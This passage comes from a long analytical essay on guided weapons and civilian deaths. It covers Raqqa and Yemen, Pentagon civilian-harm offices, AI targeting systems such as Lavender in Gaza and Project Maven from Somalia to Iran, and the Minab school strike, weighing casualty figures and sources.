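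According to RAND, the battle left 60% to 80% of the city uninhabitable. A former senior American official compared it with Aleppo, which Russia had bombed without American-style damage estimates or lists of protected sites. He told Khan that he had stopped calling the campaign the most precise in history because "it doesn't matter" if the city looks like that afterward.

Unguided bombs dropped on the same targets in Raqqa would almost certainly have killed more people. But the coalition might not have attacked those targets without guided bombs. Lewis thinks the American military uses its accuracy less to protect civilians than to "make attacks that maybe we couldn't do before". He was talking about strikes in city streets, but his description also fits the 1972 raid on the Lang Chi power station.

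### The same bombs in other hands

Many air forces now own guided bombs. The Economist's *Smart bombs have gone global* (2021) describes research by Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania on how and why these bombs spread, excluding guided missiles. The bombs are easy to export because a buyer can fit a fairly cheap kit to ordinary bombs, but the buyer also needs analysts who can tell which buildings are military targets.

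Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Jordan joined the campaign against ISIS. In March 2015 they also began bombing Yemen in a Saudi-led coalition against the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that had seized the capital, Sanaa. The Yemen Data Project, a monitoring group, counted about 25,000 air raids and nearly 9,000 civilian deaths by the truce of April 2022, or about one death for every three raids. That is close to Airwars' rate for the campaign against ISIS. The two groups count raids and deaths differently, and the Saudi-led coalition also dropped unguided bombs, so the match may be partly coincidence. Still, the similar rates give little support to the idea that American procedures made the same weapons far safer.

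Stern traces his history of the Paveway to a meeting in a remote part of northern Yemen, where a villager asked him to touch a hard sliver of shrapnel from an air strike under the skin below the villager's eye. A former US Navy bomb disposal technician and a Human Rights Watch investigator helped Stern identify the weapon as a Paveway.

On 21 January 2022 the Saudi-led coalition bombed a prison compound in Saada, in northern Yemen. Amnesty International identified fragments of a GBU-12, the 500-pound bomb in the Paveway family. Counts of the dead range from 66 to more than 90, most or all of them detainees. The coalition said that nobody had reported the site to it as a place to protect.

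American officials had argued for years over whether selling the Saudis guided bombs would save lives. Supporters of the sales said Saudi pilots would otherwise drop unguided ones. In October 2016 coalition aircraft bombed a crowded funeral hall in Sanaa and killed about 140 people. The coalition's investigators said the attack was based on false information that armed Houthi leaders were inside. Two months later the Obama administration halted a sale of about 16,000 guidance kits, and an official blamed "systemic, endemic" problems in Saudi targeting. The Trump administration approved the sale in 2017. Guidance kits can reduce aiming errors, so the argument for selling them had some force, but they could not have saved the mourners or the detainees.

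### The Pentagon's civilian-harm offices

In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten members of one Afghan family. After that strike and the Times investigation, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a review. The Pentagon's spokesman said RAND's findings on Raqqa would inform the review, Baldor reported. In August 2022 Austin published an action plan that addressed several of the causes of civilian harm found in Iraq and Syria. Commanders would get advisers on how people lived in the places they bombed. Staff would look for ways to prevent misidentification, including challenging the assumption that a target was hostile. The armed forces would record civilian harm in a common system, and a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would collect lessons and train others.

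Congress wrote the centre into law that December, but it did not stay fully staffed. In March 2025, under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon moved to close the civilian-harm offices. Finley (2026), in *US strikes targeting Houthis killed 153 civilians in Yemen last year*, writes that the Associated Press later reported that Hegseth had slashed the size of one of them. Turse (2026), in *Total Whitewash*, writes that he "gutted" the programmes.

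That same month the United States began a seven-week campaign of more than 1,000 strikes against the Houthis, who had been attacking ships in the Red Sea. In its annual report to Congress on civilian casualties, made public in August 2026, the Pentagon accepted that two of those strikes had killed 148 civilians, 80 at the port of Ras Isa and 68 at a migrant detention centre. It also accepted that a strike on a house in Sanaa had killed five more. Airwars had referred all three cases to the military.

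The two counts of the port strike nearly agree. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) gives a minimum of 84 deaths. For the whole campaign, Airwars counts at least 224 deaths in 30 or more incidents and the Yemen Data Project counts 238, while the Pentagon counts 153. As in Iraq and Syria, most of the gap comes from incidents that the military has not accepted. Another 15 attacks were still under review, according to Turse.

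Airwars counted 224 deaths in these seven weeks, nearly as many as in the previous 20 years of American strikes in Yemen. The number of strikes, about 1,000, explains much of this. There was roughly one death for every four or five strikes, no worse than Airwars' rate for the campaign against ISIS.

The two deadliest strikes hit the port at Ras Isa and a detention centre in Saada. Ras Isa was the intended target, and commanders said they wanted to cut off the Houthis' fuel and revenue. Most of the dead were port workers, and Human Rights Watch called the attack an apparent war crime. The detention centre held Ethiopian migrants, and Amnesty International found no sign of combatants there. The Saudi-led coalition had bombed the same compound in 2022, so it was publicly known that detainees were held there.

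Emily Tripp, the director of Airwars, said the Pentagon's findings suggested a military "increasingly ill-prepared" to fight and protect civilians at once. However, the strikes came only weeks after the offices began to close, and a lack of advice may not explain a commander's decision to bomb a working port. Checking the Saada coordinates against earlier reports, though, is closer to the work Austin's plan set out. The Pentagon decided that condolence payments were not appropriate for any of the three strikes and did not explain why.

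## AI-generated targets in Gaza, from 2023

In Iraq and Syria, most of the mistakes that killed civilians came before the bomb fell, when people watched video and decided what it showed. In Gaza the Israeli military used software for part of this work. The war began on 7 October 2023, when gunmen led by Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240. Israel's leaders said they would destroy Hamas, and Israel then bombed Gaza far more heavily than in any earlier war there.

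The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) have published short descriptions of the software. Most other information about it comes from Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its Hebrew partner Local Call. The magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, from November 2023, drew on seven current and former members of the intelligence services, and its *‘Lavender’* (2024) drew on six officers who had used AI to find targets during the war. Fortune (2024) noted that the six were unnamed and that it could not verify what they said. Several of them described their own part in killing families, which people rarely invent, but all had chosen to talk to a magazine that opposed the war.

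### Buildings and people

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings to attack, and Lavender marks people. The Gospel combines data from separate collections, which can include satellite images, intercepted calls, informants' reports and captured documents, and points analysts to buildings that may be linked to an armed group. According to the officers, its recommendations included the homes of suspected low-ranking fighters, and each target file gave the number of civilians an attack would probably kill. A person reviewed every target but did not need to spend long on it. IEMed (2025) describes another system, Fire Factory, which the IDF first used in 2021 to plan air raids faster.

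According to the officers, Lavender was trained on data about known members of the military wings of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It identified traits these people shared and searched for those traits in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It then gave nearly everyone a score from 1 to 100. People above a threshold became potential targets, and there were 37,000 of them at the peak.

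The commander of Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence unit, had described such a machine in a 2021 book under a pen name. His examples of suspicious traits included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Civilians also lose phones and move house in a war, so these traits would be weaker evidence of militancy after October 2023 than before. One source who had worked with Lavender's developers said the training data included civil defence workers, which made the software more likely to flag people who communicated like them.

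About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They judged that 90% had a link to Hamas, and the army then let officers act on the list without examining the evidence behind each name. For junior suspects, the officers said, the only remaining check was whether the target was a man. A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., spent about 20 seconds on each, often just listening to a voice. At that pace one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The check would catch a woman using a militant's phone but miss a son or brother who had been given it, and B. said most of Lavender's mistakes were of the second kind.

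Another program, called Where's Daddy?, tracked the people on the list and alerted officers when one of them entered his family's home. The air force then bombed the house, usually at night. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

### The military's account

The IDF rejects most of this. In *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (2024, last revised October 2026), the IDF says both systems only help analysts find and compare existing intelligence. It says an analyst must examine each suggestion independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander decides whether to strike after weighing the expected civilian harm of that particular attack. The IDF gives no figure for how long any of these steps takes. In its reply to the Guardian in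 April 2024, it called Lavender "simply a database" and denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

That denial is hard to reconcile with a lecture that the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre gave at Tel Aviv University in 2023, before the war. He described software that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said it had identified Hamas missile commanders in 2021. His staff ranked the results and chose a threshold, though he stressed that people made the final decisions. The IDF may not consider a ranking a prediction, or may no longer use that system. The lecture makes the officers' description of how Lavender works more credible, but it doesn't show how carefully anyone checked the names in October 2023.

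Both accounts could be partly true, since the IDF describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did under pressure to find more targets. Gault (2026), in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, mistakenly writes that the IDF told journalists it had not thoroughly vetted Lavender's lists. Anonymous officers made that claim, and the IDF denies it.

### From 50 targets a year to 100 a day

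The best evidence on how quickly AI produces targets comes from Israel's own military leaders. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that the army had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza. In the 2021 war, he said, its new AI-based target centre produced 100 a day, which is 730 times the old rate. He was comparing a quiet year, when few people were looking for targets, with the busiest days of a war. GRIP's *Algorithmic targeting* (2025) quotes a senior intelligence officer who called AI a "power multiplier" in the 2021 fighting.

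The number of targets Israel attacked in each war gives a fairer comparison. The IDF gave the figure for 2023, and +972 Magazine collected the others.

| War in Gaza | Length | Targets attacked | Targets a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 days | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 days | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 days | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 11 days | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 35 days | 15,000 | 429 |

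The daily rate in 2023 was about three times that of 2021, a large rise but far less than 730-fold. The 2021 war, in which the IDF first used the Gospel in combat, was no more intense than the wars of 2008 and 2012. The more telling change is that the bombing did not slow down in 2023. Intelligence sources said the air force had run out of worthwhile targets after three weeks in 2014 and after ten days in 2021. According to the NZ Herald, the IDF began the 2023 war with a list of targets compiled over years. When the list ran low, it used the Gospel to produce hundreds more and kept bombing.

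The software did not help the army decide how many targets were worth attacking. B. said that commanders shouted at his team for more, and that on days without enough names the team lowered Lavender's threshold. This added police officers and civil defence workers, "on whom it would be a shame to waste bombs". The supply of bombs then became the limit. Another officer said that attacks on junior fighters stopped after a week or two, mainly to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. This is close to a rebound effect, because the software made targets so easy to produce that the army attacked people it would once have ignored. But the army had also decided after 7 October that every member of Hamas's military wing was a target, whatever his rank, and this decision created the demand for targets.

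### How many civilians a target was worth

In 2002 an Israeli aircraft dropped a one-ton bomb on the home of Salah Shehade, the head of Hamas's military wing. It killed him, his wife, his daughter and 14 other civilians, 11 of them children, and caused an outcry in Israel. The next year, when Hamas's leaders met in a residential building, the air force chose a quarter-ton bomb to limit the harm to neighbours, and the leaders escaped.

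The officers described much higher limits on civilian deaths after 7 October, though their figures differ slightly. One said that they could kill up to 20 civilians for each junior suspect, and another said up to 15. B. remembered almost no limit at first, then 15, then five, then a higher number again. The limit of five made it difficult to attack family homes. Previously, the officers said, the army had accepted no civilian deaths for a junior target. For a senior commander, they said, the limit had risen from dozens to hundreds. One officer said that the army authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill the Hamas brigade commander Ayman Nofal in Bureij refugee camp on 17 October. +972 Magazine's *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, based on interviews with 15 intelligence and security officers, also reports that commanders accepted "triple-digit numbers" of civilian deaths in strikes on senior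 leaders underground.

American commanders fighting Islamic State usually allowed no expected civilian deaths in a strike on a low-level commander, according to General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander of that campaign. He needed special permission for a strike that might kill 15 civilians.

The IDF denies that it set fixed allowances of civilian deaths for whole categories of targets. If it did, the practice would conflict with the rule of proportionality, which requires a judgment on each attack. A fixed allowance also depends on a correct count of the people in the house, and the officers said the software that estimated that count was inaccurate. Sometimes nobody checked whether the intended target was still at home.

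A United Nations inquiry counted about 2,250 Palestinian deaths in the 2014 war, or roughly 0.4 for every target attacked. By 11 November 2023 the count was 11,078, or about 0.74 for each of the 15,000 targets. Israel attacked about four times as many targets a day as in 2014, with nearly twice as many deaths for each. The comparison is rough, because both totals include fighters and people killed in ground combat, and the IDF may not have counted targets the same way in both wars. The increase in deaths per target fits the officers' account of looser limits, as does the increase in the number of families that lost ten or more members, from 20 in the whole of the 2014 war to at least 312 by 11 November 2023.

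### New software, old bombs

About 45% of the munitions that Israeli aircraft had used in Gaza by December 2023 were unguided, according to an American intelligence estimate that CNN reported that month. The share was about a third in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, so the Israeli air force, which had some of the world's most advanced targeting software, was using a smaller proportion of guided munitions than the Americans and British had twenty years earlier.

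Three intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that the army used only unguided bombs against junior suspects on Lavender's list because guided bombs were expensive and in short supply. The army spared suspects who lived in high-rises, because killing them would have required an expensive bomb that could destroy a single floor. If a building had only a few floors, officers could destroy all of it. American staff officers had reasoned the same way in Vietnam and the Gulf, but in Gaza the army dropped the cheaper bombs on homes.

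The IDF told the Guardian in April 2024 that a "clear majority" of its munitions were guided. That is compatible with the American estimate if a little over half counts as a clear majority, or if the share had risen since December. The IDF added that its aircraft use computers to release unguided bombs accurately, as American fighters did in 1991.

Guided bombs would have protected the neighbours more than the people inside these houses. A guided bomb heavy enough to flatten a small house kills the family inside as surely as an unguided bomb that hits it. Attacking the man somewhere else, or not at all, would have protected the family best. The software could pick the wrong man, and unguided bombs added the risk of hitting the house next door, which neither Lavender nor the Gospel could reduce.

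### Ten per cent of 37,000

If Lavender was wrong about 10% of the people it marked, as the sample suggested, then about 3,700 of the 37,000 were on the list by mistake before anyone considered a strike. Those 3,700 people would be only about 0.16% of Gaza's population. Because civilians vastly outnumber fighters, a program can classify almost every civilian correctly and still produce a list with thousands of wrong names.

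The 10% figure comes from a sample of 300, so the plausible range is about 6.6% to 13.4%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The sample also came from one threshold setting. Officers lowered the threshold at times before the list peaked at 37,000, and a lower threshold normally brings in more mistakes. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 fighters in Gaza. If Lavender had found all of them, the other 7,000 people, or 19% of the list, would not have been Hamas fighters. Some would have been members of Islamic Jihad, but probably not all.

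The sample measured affiliation with Hamas, a looser test than the legal one. A police officer or civil defence worker on the Hamas government's payroll could count as a correct result and still be a civilian. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) raised a similar concern that Lavender and the other tools relied on faulty data and rough approximations.

The figure of 3,700 refers to people wrongly marked, not to deaths, and nobody outside the IDF knows how many people on the list the air force attacked. It cannot have attacked most of them and killed close to the reported limit of civilians each time. Fifteen civilian deaths for each of 37,000 targets would come to 555,000, nearly a quarter of Gaza's population, and about 15,000 people had died by late November 2023. Some of the people wrongly marked were never bombed, and others were out when the bomb fell. The figure also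 excludes people who died beside a target, including the families of men whom Lavender had identified correctly. If the officers are right about the limits, the people killed beside targets may well outnumber the men marked by mistake.

### The dead, and what software explains

Gaza's death toll had reached 74,812 by 5 December 2026, about one in 31 of the pre-war population, according to medical sources cited in WAFA's *Gaza death toll surges to 74,812 since onset of Israeli aggression* (2026). South China Morning Post's *Palestinian death toll tops 73,000 despite ongoing Gaza truce* (2026) reports that it had passed 73,000 in June. By the Palestinian count, Israeli forces have killed 1,739 people since a ceasefire took effect in October 2025. Thousands more bodies are still under the rubble.

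Gaza's Hamas-run health ministry does not separate fighters from civilians in its death toll. The Israeli military reportedly considers the total reliable, but the share of civilians is in dispute. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* describes an internal army database of militants whom intelligence officers listed as certainly or probably dead in May 2025. The ministry's toll was then 53,000, so a civilian share of 83% implies about 9,000 dead militants. In January 2025, the military had said publicly that it had killed nearly 20,000 militants, which would make the civilian share about 57% of the 47,000 deaths then recorded.

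The database is the better evidence, because officers had to match each death to a known person. It would miss fighters whom Israeli intelligence had never identified, including recent recruits, so the true civilian share may be somewhat below 83%. Both figures cover everyone killed in the war, whether by artillery, troops or aircraft, and whether or not software had proposed the target, so neither measures the effect of AI.

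Several of the deadliest decisions did not require AI. The army decided to attack fighters in their homes, to accept more civilian deaths, and to stop firing small warning shots at roofs where it believed an enemy was present. In the first five days it dropped 6,000 bombs, and by its own count half of its 2,687 targets were "power targets", a category that includes high-rise blocks and public buildings. All of this happened before the army approved the general use of Lavender's list. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, the fault lay with the human rules and not with malfunctioning machines. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* goes further, concluding that Israeli personnel knowingly approved every target, whether a person or a program had generated it. That is persuasive about responsibility, but twenty seconds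 is not enough to give the person approving a strike the full knowledge that the commentary assumes.

Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that the software's speed made the scale of the killing possible and made mass bombing look like thousands of separate, defensible decisions. The first claim is plausible for the weeks after the old target list ran low, but not for the opening days. The second points to a real weakness in the law, which judges attacks one at a time. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org, the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak argue that Lavender violates the law of war. Their case is strong if the officers described Lavender's use accurately, and much weaker if analysts did examine each name.

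In *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, Radeljić (2026) treats AI as an active participant in the violence and warns that states can blame deaths on an algorithm's errors. In public, the IDF has instead insisted that people identified every target and approved every strike. Responsibility is more likely to blur inside the chain of command. B. said he trusted a statistical machine more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The machine "did it coldly," he said, and "that made it easier."

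Software probably raised the number of deaths per strike in at least one way, because a program called Where's Daddy? let the army time attacks on thousands of men for when they were at home with their families. A human team could have done this for a few dozen commanders, as Israeli intelligence had in earlier wars, but not for thousands of men. The army chose to strike men at home, and the program made that practical on a large scale.

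According to The Jerusalem Post, the IDF told the Washington Post that its tools had, if anything, "minimized collateral damage". Better intelligence could have that effect, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* agrees that such software could make targeting more accurate, but concludes that the IDF used it mainly for speed. The IDF has not published the log of strikes needed to test its claim, which would have to record whether a person or a program first proposed each target, how many civilians the planners expected to kill, and how many died.

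## Project Maven, from Somalia in 2017 to Iran in 2026

The American military was using software to find targets several years before the war in Gaza. The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to relieve its overstretched drone-video analysts. By 2026 it had grown into a system that supported almost every American strike in the first weeks of a war with Iran.

Much of the public record comes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026), which draws on hundreds of interviews. The project has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years, and its budget is secret. Kraus (2026), reviewing the book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, concedes that the people who ran the project may sometimes have given Manson a selective view.

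### From drone video to a list of targets

Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, led Maven until late 2021. In Afghanistan, a few months after the September 2001 attacks, he had kept the names of al-Qaeda targets in Excel tables and drawn the links between them in PowerPoint. In 2011 he helped bring in software from Palantir, an American data company, which combined records that different units held separately. The combined records showed that American forces had raided one location at least 20 times. For Maven he wanted software that could interpret video. To win approval, a colleague paid a start-up $120,000 for a model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared.

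Image recognition of this kind learns from examples. People mark the vehicles and people in many frames of video, and the program adjusts itself until its marks match theirs. It can then label similar shapes in new video as "vehicle" or "person", but the label doesn't show whether a person is a fighter. The program is also less accurate where the landscape differs from its examples. In new terrain, the first Maven models were less than 30% accurate, and at times less than 10%, according to Manson's figures in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026).

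In December 2017 the team installed the software at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia from which American special forces were fighting al-Shabaab, an Islamist insurgent group. Colin Carroll, who managed Maven's introduction into military units, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan. The special forces found the software useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help they later got some use out of it, though more than half of its detections were still wrong. During one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human observer had missed.

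A wrong detection does little harm if somebody looks at the video and rejects it, but it becomes dangerous when people stop looking. One officer told Manson about agreeing with the software's conclusions "in a rapid staccato: 'Accept. Accept. Accept.'"

By the end of 2018 Maven was in use at more than 60 sites. Google, one of the contractors, had decided that year not to renew its contract after its employees protested. Palantir, meanwhile, was building the Maven Smart System, which shows drone video, satellite pictures, radar, intelligence reports and the software's detections on one screen. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting in 2020. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used it to send the Ukrainians "points of interest", the approximate positions of possible Russian targets. It sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest day.

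The platform later gained a language model, Anthropic's Claude. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), by a scholar and former naval intelligence officer, describes how Maven's algorithms pick out potential targets in satellite and other data, while Claude helps planners sort the information and set priorities. The article classes both as decision support because people choose what to attack. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps in 2022, agreed with Manson that Maven was a weapons system. The label has legal consequences, but the definition used in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons would exclude Maven because it requires a single system that both selects a target and strikes it.

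### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven's software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) investigation for Airwars, points out that the public learned of the software's role only from Manson's book.

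A survivor named Barakat told the American radio network NPR that he and two friends were farm labourers driving home from work at an olive press, about 300 metres from the raid. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and part of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

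If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and people then judged it a threat, at night and close to a raid on the most wanted man in the region. Without the detection they would probably have left it alone, because none of them had seen it. Better detection can therefore raise the number of civilians killed if it shows a commander more things to attack but little about who is inside them. But the vehicle could have held fighters, in which case the detection might have saved the raiding party.

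People who worked on Maven usually argue that it saves civilians. In August 2021 a drone strike in Kabul, in which Maven had no part, killed ten members of one family. A member of the Maven team wrote that the family would have been alive if Google's resistance had not delayed the software. AI could have helped if it had picked out children whom the analysts had missed, but the claim assumes that the software would have found the right thing and that the crew would have held fire because of it. At Barisha the software found something, and the commander attacked. A Google engineer who had opposed the contract told Manson that people always say AI will save lives, "And they don't really specify how."

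### Strikes and deaths in Somalia

Airwars has records of American strikes in Somalia since 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny, an AI news site, summarised the figures from The Intercept's version of the article.

| Somalia | Two years to December 2017 | Two years from December 2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
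| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | about 1.4 times |

Strikes increased by a factor of 2.4 and deaths per strike by a factor of 1.3, so total deaths increased by a factor of about 3.2. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. So of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 came from the larger number of strikes and 19 from the increase in deaths per strike.

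The rise in strikes is too large to be due to chance, but the rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be. About nine of the 64 strikes in the first period harmed civilians (one in seven), compared with about 31 of the 153 in the second (one in five). Even if the risk to civilians in each strike had not changed, a gap at least that wide would appear more than a quarter of the time. The strikes that harmed civilians were no deadlier than before, with about 2.8 deaths each in the first period and 2.5 in the second.

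The comparison must include some weaker allegations, because its figures are higher than Airwars' counts of better-supported ones. It includes about 40 harmful strikes in four years, but when The Intercept (2020) described Airwars' new database, Airwars had graded only 31 of 61 alleged incidents since 2007 as fair or confirmed. It also includes 104 civilian deaths, while Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 since 2007 in incidents of that standard. The weaker allegations affect the totals more than the ratio between the periods, unless reporting improved over those years. It may have, since Airwars took over the data from another group midway through the second period and refined it.

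The rules for strikes also changed. In 2017, shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened this rule and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Because the change came late in the first period, some of the 64 strikes took place under the looser rules, and the comparison may understate the effect of the change.

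Looser rules would produce the pattern in the table, with more strikes and a higher risk in each. They also fit the timing better than Maven does, because the special forces at first disconnected the software. The Intercept's headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is accurate but could suggest that AI caused the rise, which Shabibi doesn't claim. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and the article concludes that establishing its role in a large enough sample is "nigh impossible".

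A before-and-after comparison in another country could easily give the opposite result. Maven reached the campaign in Iraq and Syria in the same month, December 2017, just after the battles of Mosul and Raqqa. Strikes and civilian deaths there then fell steeply because Islamic State had lost its cities, so crediting the software for the decline would be just as unjustified.

The comparison is stronger evidence against the claim that AI protected civilians in Somalia. Palantir told Shabibi that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the Somali figures don't support that. Maven might have lowered the risk to civilians while the looser rules raised it by more.

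Nobody outside the military can continue the comparison with equally good information, because the US command for Africa stopped publishing casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments in 2025, the year the Pentagon cut its civilian-harm offices. The United States had launched at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by 1 December, according to DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*. This is more than the average of about 77 a year in the two years after Maven arrived.

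### Iran: 13,000 targets in a month

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours they killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and hit more than 1,000 targets, though The Washington Post attributed the 1,000 targets to the American military alone. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), an analysis in Newsweek, reports that the total had reached 13,000 after a month.

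Hudson (2026) writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, a commentary for the website Foreign Policy In Focus, that Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 American strikes. According to Hudson, Maven and Claude processed classified intelligence, suggested coordinates and ranked targets, and planning that had once taken weeks happened in real time. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had resisted the Pentagon's push to widen the military use of its models, and in March Reuters reported that Palantir faced the task of removing Anthropic's technology from Maven.

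A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. The average for the month was about 430 a day, almost the same as the Israeli rate in the first five weeks of the war in Gaza. It is hard to tell how much of this speed came from AI. In 1991, without AI, the American air force and navy flew about 930 attack sorties a day over Iraq and Kuwait, and before the 2003 invasion planners listed more than 11,000 aim points. The speed in Iran also depended on decades of investment and on skilled staff, according to the Georgia Tech article. Aircraft and missiles were fast enough long before Maven, but preparing targets was slow, and by Hudson's account this is the step that got faster.

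More targets bring more errors, even if the work is as careful as before. The Pentagon said that in Yugoslavia in 1999 it had mislocated one target in 900, which led it to bomb the Chinese embassy. At that rate, a list of 13,000 targets would contain about 14 such mistakes.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh, a girls' elementary school in Minab in southern Iran. The reported death toll has changed several times. In March, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported at least 168 dead. A few days later, the Iranian foreign minister said more than 175 students and teachers had been killed, according to *UN rights chief urges US to conclude probe* (Arab News, 2026). In November, O'Connor reported 156 dead, 120 of them children. The figures come largely from Iranian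 officials, but UN investigators also put the toll at more than 150, including about 120 children.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's ideological armed force. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite pictures shows that the building was once inside the base's perimeter, and that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. A target file last updated before the wall appeared would describe the school as part of the base. More recent information was easy to find on the school's public website, which had photographs of its pupils, and in satellite images of the building.

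The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a group of independent experts who report to the Human Rights Council, reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe that American forces carried out the attack and that the attack was a war crime. AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that, according to the mission, the United States had intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and launched the strike without adequately checking that intelligence. The mission found no sign that anybody had used the school for military purposes.

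The mission called the strike an indiscriminate attack and described the failure to verify the target as worse than negligence. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the United States "intentionally targeted" the school. The mission did conclude that the missiles were aimed at that building and had not missed the base next door. But it found recklessness rather than an intent to kill schoolgirls, because it thought the Americans knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and fired anyway. Its standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe", is also lower than the one a criminal court requires.

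According to the mission, the Minab strike was a target error, and the accuracy of the missiles meant that the school took their full force. The two explanations for the error don't fit together perfectly. Civil society groups quoted by the mission thought old intelligence was the most likely cause. That would make the strike similar to the one on the embassy in Belgrade, where the databases held an address three years out of date. The report of a commander on site suggests an error more like the 50 failed strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003, when crews bombed houses on the basis of fresh but thin intelligence. Both explanations could be true if planners believed that a commander was at the base and relied on an old file to choose the building.

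It is unclear whether AI contributed. O'Connor cites several media reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Hudson noted in July that the exact role of AI had not been made public. AsiaOne's account of the UN findings attributes the fault to verification and does not mention software. Maven supported almost all the strikes, so it probably displayed or passed on the target, but that does not show that it selected the target.

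Each possible explanation would call for a different remedy, and only the Pentagon's records can show which is correct. The software may have proposed or ranked the building because of an old entry in its data, in which case the fault lay in the data and in how much weight people gave to the ranking. An officer may have chosen the building from the old file before the software was involved, in which case the same strike could have happened in 1999. Or the software may have shortened the time for review so much that nobody looked at a recent picture.

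The last possibility, a shortage of time, can explain missed checks on mobile launchers and on leaders who may leave within the hour, but it explains much less about fixed buildings that planners listed in advance. Twenty-five analysts could have spent an hour on each of the first 1,000 targets in one 40-hour week before the war began. Spending an hour on each of the 13,000 targets would take about 54 analysts working eight-hour days throughout the month. The hour is an invented figure, and some targets need far more, but it is enough to compare an old file on a fixed building with a new satellite picture.

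Software could also have done part of this checking by comparing each target's file with recent images and public websites, and it might have flagged a wall, a playground or a page of school photographs. Lawrence Lewis, the former government adviser who had warned about undercounted mistakes in the war against Islamic State, told O'Connor that AI tools usually lack features for protecting civilians because the armed forces seldom ask for them.

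The UN mission reached the same conclusion about a second attack that day, on a sports hall in the city of Lamerd, which killed 22 people, including five children. It thought the weapon was the PrSM, a guided missile that the US Army launches from the ground. According to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), the missiles scattered clouds of tungsten pellets over the sports complex and the homes around it. Such a missile can arrive exactly where its crew aimed it and still kill people across a wide area. US Central Command had said in March that American forces launched no strikes into Lamerd that day, so the attacker's identity is in dispute, unlike at Minab.

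### The unpublished investigation

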